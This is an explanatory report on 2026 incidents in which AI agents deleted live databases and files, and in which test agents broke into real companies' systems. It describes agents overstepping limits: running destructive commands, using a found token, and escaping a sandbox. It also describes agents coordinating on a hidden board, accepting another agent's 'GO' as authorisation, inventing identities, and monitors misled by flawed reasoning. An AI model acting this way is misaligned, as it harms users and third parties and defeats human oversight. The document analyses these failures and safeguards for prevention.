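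Two of the study's authors later co-wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a November essay that launched a research organisation. The essay describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. It cites the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected two papers written by agents.

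They call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They therefore want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, alongside work on the models.

The Princeton results don't support the chasm, because success is as easy to verify on GAIA as on τ-bench. Reliability rose on the structured τ-bench and did not change on the more open GAIA, but GAIA is open-ended only in how an agent can search for answers. The answers themselves are short, and a program compares them with the correct ones. The two rejected papers can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

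If they are right about the gap, agents' poor ability to recognise their own mistakes matters most in open-ended tasks. The shop has no program to check the clean-up of its test records, so it would need the agent to stop at Ms Testa's account and ask.

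## 2026: more deletions, and the dispute over who is to blame

In 2026 people kept reporting that agents had destroyed their live data, as Replit's agent had in July 2025. Most of them got the data back, often from a copy they couldn't reach themselves. They and the companies involved then argued about whether to blame the agent's judgement or the access it had been given.

### February: a course platform and a photo library

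Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who teaches data skills, manages his online course platform with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file". Without that file, it assumes that nothing exists yet. On 26 February Grigorev was working on a new computer and had left the file on his old one. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes what followed:

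1. Claude Code ran Terraform without the state file, so Terraform began building a second copy of everything.
2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
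4. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file, because this was "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

The command removed the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared as well. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill.

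"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but Terraform could not have deleted the real platform until the agent swapped the state files, and Grigorev didn't notice the swap.

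The same month, the venture capitalist Davidov said that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, had deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos while organising his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent used a command that bypasses the Trash, and Apple support helped him restore the photos from iCloud. His account is the only evidence for this case.

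### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day. His post received more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

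According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it ran into a credential problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the live data on Railway, the company that hosted the database.

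On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his post before he knew whether the rest could be saved. Railway then recovered the database, as Abdelwahab reported on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Leib reports that Crane and Railway both say the data is back. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption and the work of repairing the records, not three months of bookings.

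Crane and Railway both say the agent used a Railway token, and both published the deletion request, which went to Railway's address. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, incorrectly writes that the agent found an AWS key.

The founder and the host disagree about whether that token had to be so powerful. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

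Crane was therefore wrong that no narrower token existed, but his complaint still has some merit. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, and he doesn't mention one that only allows managing domains. Even a token limited to the live project might have been able to delete that project's database.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so that deleting the volume deleted both, and he quotes Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab says the request only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. The recovery supports Railway's account, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether a usable copy existed.

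Railway kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent by a program took effect at once. Applying the same safeguard to those requests would have spared him the wait. The company knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that program requests caused "immediate, permanent deletion". Railway extended the 48-hour delay to such requests only after the PocketOS deletion.

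Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, but not himself. He pointed out that he had paid for the most capable model and given it explicit safety rules. Cursor's documentation also described guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Users on Railway's forum were less sympathetic. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply suggested that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Another asked for keys with narrower permissions. Both suggestions are reasonable, since a stored key is more dangerous the more it can do.

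Crane also presented the agent's written confession as proof of which rules it broke. Like the Replit agent's "panic", the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rules are easier to verify because Crane could compare the confession with his own project instructions and Cursor's published ones.

### July and September: two stories from Reddit

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post from July. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure.

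The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma makes this comparison in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 descriptions of tools, and began rebuilding them from an outdated plan. Two tables were lost because the plan didn't include them.

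The agent then stopped and reported the damage without being asked, which many agents fail to do. Backups and other sources saved most of the data, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. No one else has confirmed the developer's account.

The evidence for September's case is even weaker. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, which makes the claim hard to check. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second, too fast for someone watching to save more than a fraction of them.

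### October: the Swedish television season

On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start a month later. According to Örn's summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), unnamed sources said the production company had given an agent access to the server, where it erased hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

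TV4 then investigated and blamed human error. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) quotes TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, who said that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so editors are recutting the season for 2027.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's denial but still opened by stating that an agent had deleted the work. It also noted that nobody had reported what the agent was doing on the server. A named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources who gave no details of the agent, although TV4 has an interest in how the story looks and "human error" is vague. Unless more evidence emerges, this case shouldn't be counted as a deletion by an agent. It is still a good example of a failed backup, which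 does as much harm when a person deletes the files.

### Kiro and "user error"

Amazon engineers use the company's coding agent, Kiro, on AWS's own systems. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of them in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let the agent make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers had also skipped the approval from a second person that such changes normally need.

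Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, a tool customers use to view their costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production.

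Employees also told the newspaper about an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. In its comments for the article, Amazon referred to "both instances" and said the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing service. The next day, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if "affected AWS" means "affected AWS's customers". There probably was a second incident that Amazon considers too small to count.

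Amazon had called the presence of AI tools a "coincidence". Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but fairly objected that no person did. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. This claim matters more, because an agent that makes the same mistakes as engineers, equally often, needs no special limits. Amazon didn't publish figures to support it.

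Even if user error caused the outage, Amazon was still largely responsible, because it built the agent, ran the platform and employed the user.

### A careful person with the same access

One way to test the two explanations is to ask whether a careful engineer with the same permissions would have caused the same loss. If so, the permissions are the better explanation. If not, the agent's judgement contributed to the loss.

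| Case | What a careful engineer would probably have done | What would have limited the loss anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Course platform | Read Terraform's list of what it was about to destroy, and seen the database on it | Deletion protection on the database |
| PocketOS | Asked for the right credential | A token that could not delete volumes |
| Kiro | Asked a colleague to approve the change | A role without permission to delete the environment |
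| July database | Given Prisma an empty scratch database | No access to the live database |

By this test, the agent's judgement mattered in all four cases, though least clearly in Kiro's. Deleting and recreating an environment is routine when nothing important depends on it, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources explained what Kiro knew about this one. PocketOS is the clearest case, because an engineer who hits a login problem in a test environment doesn't usually search unrelated files for another password, and would want to know what a volume contained before deleting it.

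But real engineers aren't always careful. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, read the agent's proposal to destroy everything and agreed with it. A hurried person could also have made the July mistake, because a command that compares two things doesn't sound destructive.

The test also shows why permissions that are tolerable for a person may be unsafe for an agent. A company that leaves a powerful token in an old file is relying on its staff not to go looking for one, probably without having thought about it. Giving an agent its operator's permissions, as Amazon's employees described, gives it the same access without the human habits that made that access safe enough.

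Railway concedes much of this in its explanation. Abdelwahab writes that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. He also says that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. The agent in the July case did stop, so this isn't true of every agent. But a host that believes agents usually behave this way has a strong reason to prevent a single request from destroying a customer's database.

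As with Replit, both explanations can be true of the same deletion, but they imply different answers about who could prevent the next one. The company behind a model can make bad choices rarer, and the company hosting the data can make them reversible for all its customers. Users can limit an agent's access, but only with the controls those companies provide and explain. It is therefore hard to put most of the blame on Crane when Railway had not made clear what the token could access. Grigorev had better controls available and has a weaker excuse, as he says himself.

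### What the incident counts measure

Comparing failures per task for AI tools and people could settle Amazon's claim that the tools make no more mistakes, but the published collections of incidents can't be used to calculate those rates.

Al Hasan and Biswas, whose study of GitHub complaints also found many false reports, began with 16,586 issues users had filed about 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, 100 involved an agent getting around an access limit, and 170 led to data loss. In one case an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, erasing 23 days of work. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 high or critical in severity.

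That 60% doesn't mean that most agent failures are severe, because a developer who loses a month's work is much more likely to file a complaint than one who loses five minutes. Bug fixing and configuration accounted for more than 65% of the failures, but they may also be much of what developers ask agents to do. The three language models could also have discarded genuine failures before any person saw them.

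*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on a wider range of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press. Its curators merged 602 candidates into 487 records, up to 5 September 2026. Attackers played no part in 92 of these, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. According to the registry, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security test, involve an attacker. A company that used only tests like this would not check its agents for the kind of failure that happened at PocketOS.

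The registry doesn't settle whether more autonomy brings more risk. Among the 336 records where a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But researchers often publish weaknesses in assistants before anyone is hurt, whereas an accident with an autonomous agent usually becomes public because it did damage. When the curators adjusted the full catalogue for how events came to light, the share involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy. Some groups in that adjustment contain only one or two records, so it doesn't rule out an effect of autonomy.

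The registry can't settle the dispute over permissions because the tools the agent could reach are listed as "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. The curators disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, also comes from a security vendor, Cyera.

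The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks that agents attempted, including those that went well. If the 134 destructive operations were the only ones, and users had given those tools a million tasks, the rate would be about one in 7,500. With a billion tasks, it would be about one in 7.5 million. Neither collection shows which is closer, and both miss the deletions that victims didn't report or notice.

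The companies that run agents have some of the missing numbers. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, but this measures how often an agent could do lasting harm, not how often it chose wrongly. A company with complete logs could randomly sample irreversible actions, ask users whether they had wanted them, and publish the result. It could do the same for changes its engineers made by hand, which would provide the comparison needed to test Amazon's claim.

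### Limits, copies and delays

Least privilege and approval steps can prevent a deletion. Delayed deletion leaves time to cancel it, and with a separate backup the data can be restored afterwards.

Grigorev argues, in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. The July case supports this, because a filter that looked for words like "delete" and "drop" would probably have let a comparison command through, while a read-only database account would have stopped the reset. But the developer wanted the agent to repair the database, which it can't do with read-only access. It would have needed a copy to work on, with a person or a fixed program applying the finished change to the original.

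Backups failed in several of these cases because they could be lost together with the data. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. He has also built a program that restores the latest backup to a new database at about 3 a.m. each night, runs a simple query on it and then switches it off. This checks that the backup can be restored as well as that it exists. TV4 learned from its own incident that a backup can exist and still fail to restore.

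Delayed deletion is the easiest protection for customers, who don't have to set anything up or judge whether a request is sensible. Railway's 48-hour delay would have limited the PocketOS deletion to a short outage. But the delay covers only actions that the host recognises as deletions. In the July case, Prisma emptied the database's tables but did not delete the database itself, so a delay on deleting whole volumes would have made no difference.

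### Approving without reading

Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message, which is stronger than an on-screen warning. Prisma, the company behind the database tool, writes that when a warning blocks an unattended command, the error message includes the setting that skips the warning, and agents then use it. It describes a request to change one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to production. People are not much safer with a prompt they can clear with a single key. Prisma says it has since made its older tool harder to misuse.

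A text message proves that a person answered, but not that they understood the request. Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment stopped only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. The same weakness appeared in a real system when Grigorev had a chance to stop the destroy command and didn't.

A second approver helps less than it seems to. If two people each independently stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they stop about 25%. Amazon's reviewers probably do better, because they look at fewer changes and have something real at stake. But the second reviewer may relax because the first has already approved, which would lower the combined figure.

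Grigorev has gone further and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. The agent prepares a plan, which he reads and runs himself. That suits one person who changes his servers occasionally. At a large company, people would soon be approving plans without reading them again, unless the company required approval only for the few actions that can't be undone.

If Anthropic's 0.8% estimate is roughly right, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 tool calls. Most people could read eight requests properly, but the software would first have to recognise which actions were irreversible, and the destructive one in July looked like a harmless comparison.

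## Summer 2026: agents break into outside systems

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a password somebody had left in a file. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone much further. They had escaped a closed test and broken into another company's systems. By 18 September Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

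AI companies run these tests before releasing a model to find out how well it can hack. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the most a model can do.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone and offline began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server in May, while the company was training new research models. The agents later got online through the server. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on the server in early July didn't know about the messages. They repaired the server, and security tests resumed.

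By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were online again. Many were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents searched outside services for answers, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data, and a few copied private test material into a public dataset.

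Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account two days later.

Most of the agents already had the flag they needed, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the test also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the days of further intrusion could not have raised their scores.

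One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it accepted as authorisation. An approval step offers no protection if an agent accepts approval from another agent. Some agents read the board and declined to join in.

OpenAI judged the behaviour misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot". It also faulted its own supervision. It had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a later test, adding the software and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

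### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August while preparing records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

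In all four incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
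| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

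In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had been misinformed and arguably had grounds to treat what they found as simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. People had made the same mistake when they relied on the Replit agent's account of its "panic".

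The new judgement rests on experiments with the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the run, without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely than the original to read them as signs of a real system. That alone doesn't prove the original was biased, because the copies also hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of bias. Researchers restarted the run at various points and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

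Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". The other fault it names is recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish the task even when that could do harm. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used "misaligned" only for a model with a goal of its own, but it now uses the word for models that never stopped pursuing the goal Anthropic had given them. Anthropic's search found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions.

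The six runs reported in July amount to about one in every 23,500 runs. But when Anthropic built a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a seriously harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. A model can rarely cause harm on average but cause it most of the time in an unusual situation, in this case a task with no permitted solution and an open connection. The newer models' figure may not carry over to real systems, because they took the harmful actions only after correctly stating that the replica was simulated.

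### Meta, Google and a British government test

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a set-up error by Irregular left the model online. Irregular said it was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and "did not involve a sandbox escape". Meta attributed the breach to the error and promised a full account once it had the facts.

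Google's incidents happened in May but became public only on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model was meant to be offline, but it entered three companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

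Google had known about the incidents since late July. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) reports that Google confirmed them after the Wall Street Journal approached it, and said they hadn't warranted disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but it usually kept attacking when researchers restarted that run from earlier points. Google's model stopped in all three incidents, which is more encouraging than a single stop, but Google would need to repeat the runs to know whether it had been lucky.

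The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some directed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

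AISI had not told the agents in its prompts what they must not do online. In some runs, an error led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

All these agents had been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives that order. But Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent doing health research accessed non-public data on an Australian Medicare portal. Although the agent was being trained or tested rather than working for a customer, its task was much closer to what customers ask for, which makes Anthropic's view less reassuring.

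### From too weak to poorly supervised

In 2025 Gary Marcus had complained that agents could do little reliably. In a PBS NewsHour segment by Brangham and Norris on 31 August 2026, he warned that the systems were clearly "getting stronger and more powerful", partly because developers now run them in loops until they get something right. He still thought they lacked comprehension, so people couldn't simply tell them not to steal passwords and expect them to understand. He criticized OpenAI most harshly, accusing it of ignoring warning signs and neglecting basic sandboxing and monitoring.

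The loops help explain how unreliable agents became dangerous, since an attacker can keep trying after a failure. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left time for many failed attempts.

Marcus used to argue that agents failed at their tasks because they lacked understanding, and he now gives the same explanation when they succeed by unacceptable means. The explanation is no easier to test than before, and some evidence points the other way. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so the idea of authorisation does affect what the model does, even if it lacks understanding in other ways.

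He was right about OpenAI's monitoring, as the company conceded in its own report. He was less fair about the sandbox. OpenAI had one, and its agents got through it by finding previously unknown flaws. Still, connecting the sandbox to a server with internet access was risky.

In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behaviour. The analyst Patrick Moorhead says that trust in the leading models has eroded and that companies now give security more weight when choosing a supplier.

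### Reliability, judgement or containment

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face case more of a containment story than an attacker story, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. This is hard to dispute for the tests Irregular built, because the models could not have attacked anyone if the connection had been closed, as everybody believed it was. On this reading, an owner should decide what an agent can reach and then check that the limit works.

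Falsely telling the model that it had no internet access, as Anthropic's prompts did, may have been worse than saying nothing. A model that has been told it is offline has a reason to treat a real company as part of the test. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

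A technical limit would have prevented most of the deletions in 2025 and 2026, but OpenAI's agents got past the limit meant to contain them. A read-only account is still good protection for a shop's database, because few customers ask an agent to hunt for security flaws. But with agents this capable, a company can't assume that one barrier will hold, and needs a second barrier or a monitor behind it.

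If the main failure was one of judgement, an agent's permissions extend in practice beyond its settings to any password it can find and any weakness it can exploit, unless it reliably declines to use them. A company would then need evidence of how an agent behaves when its task is impossible, as well as how often it succeeds. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise impossible tasks and stop.

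The agents also behaved inconsistently, which the Princeton researchers count as a failure of reliability. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join an attack that others carried out, and Anthropic's research model would usually not have stopped. An owner who sees an agent behave well once therefore learns little about how it will behave on the next run.

These readings are compatible, but an owner setting permissions should put containment first, because they can't fix a model's judgement. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it was misled by the model's faulty reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The check in Claude Code's auto mode, which customers use, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

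### Stunts and "rogue" agents

Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research also asked whether the worry was real or marketing. It said that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting, and that it was unclear whether models were escaping on their own.

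The theory that these incidents were publicity stunts fits the facts poorly, although a company can profit from a frightening story about its product. Hugging Face announced the first attack before OpenAI did, and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper called. The objection to calling the incidents escapes is stronger. The models from Anthropic, Meta and Google used access that people had left open, and only OpenAI's agents forced their way out. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explained how this happened at Anthropic and Meta. Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled safeguards, though AISI had not expected such severe behaviour.

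Others objected to the language used to describe the incident. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and wants to distinguish what the models did from what the system around them permitted. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* considers the incident serious without any human-like description. Marcus told PBS that everyday vocabulary makes human-like wording hard to avoid. OpenAI makes little effort to avoid it in its report, which refers to a "swarm" and describes agents debating ethics. The objection is sound, but it changes little for Hugging Face, because the agents entered its servers regardless of whether "rogue" is the right word.

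### Demands and responses

Marcus wanted standards that are updated as best practice changes, as in finance, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. She overstated the Meta incident by referring to "malicious behavior" and to models' successful efforts to get online, since the connection was already open. Her questions were more careful, such as whether the task was solvable and whether anyone was watching in real time.

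The companies acted most on monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check that blocks escape attempts before they run. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is closed and the task solvable, and it supports a coordinated, verifiable way for the industry to pace its development. AISI will require testers to justify internet access each time.

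Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On 6 October OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and admitted that "we also should have handled our response better" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*). He said staff could now intervene at once to stop training if models misused the internet.

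The companies set these rules for themselves, and the rules can't create the liability Marcus asked for. They also leave disclosure largely to each company's discretion. Google waited about seven weeks to disclose its three cases. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, and it was outside researchers, not OpenAI, who revealed the attack in September.
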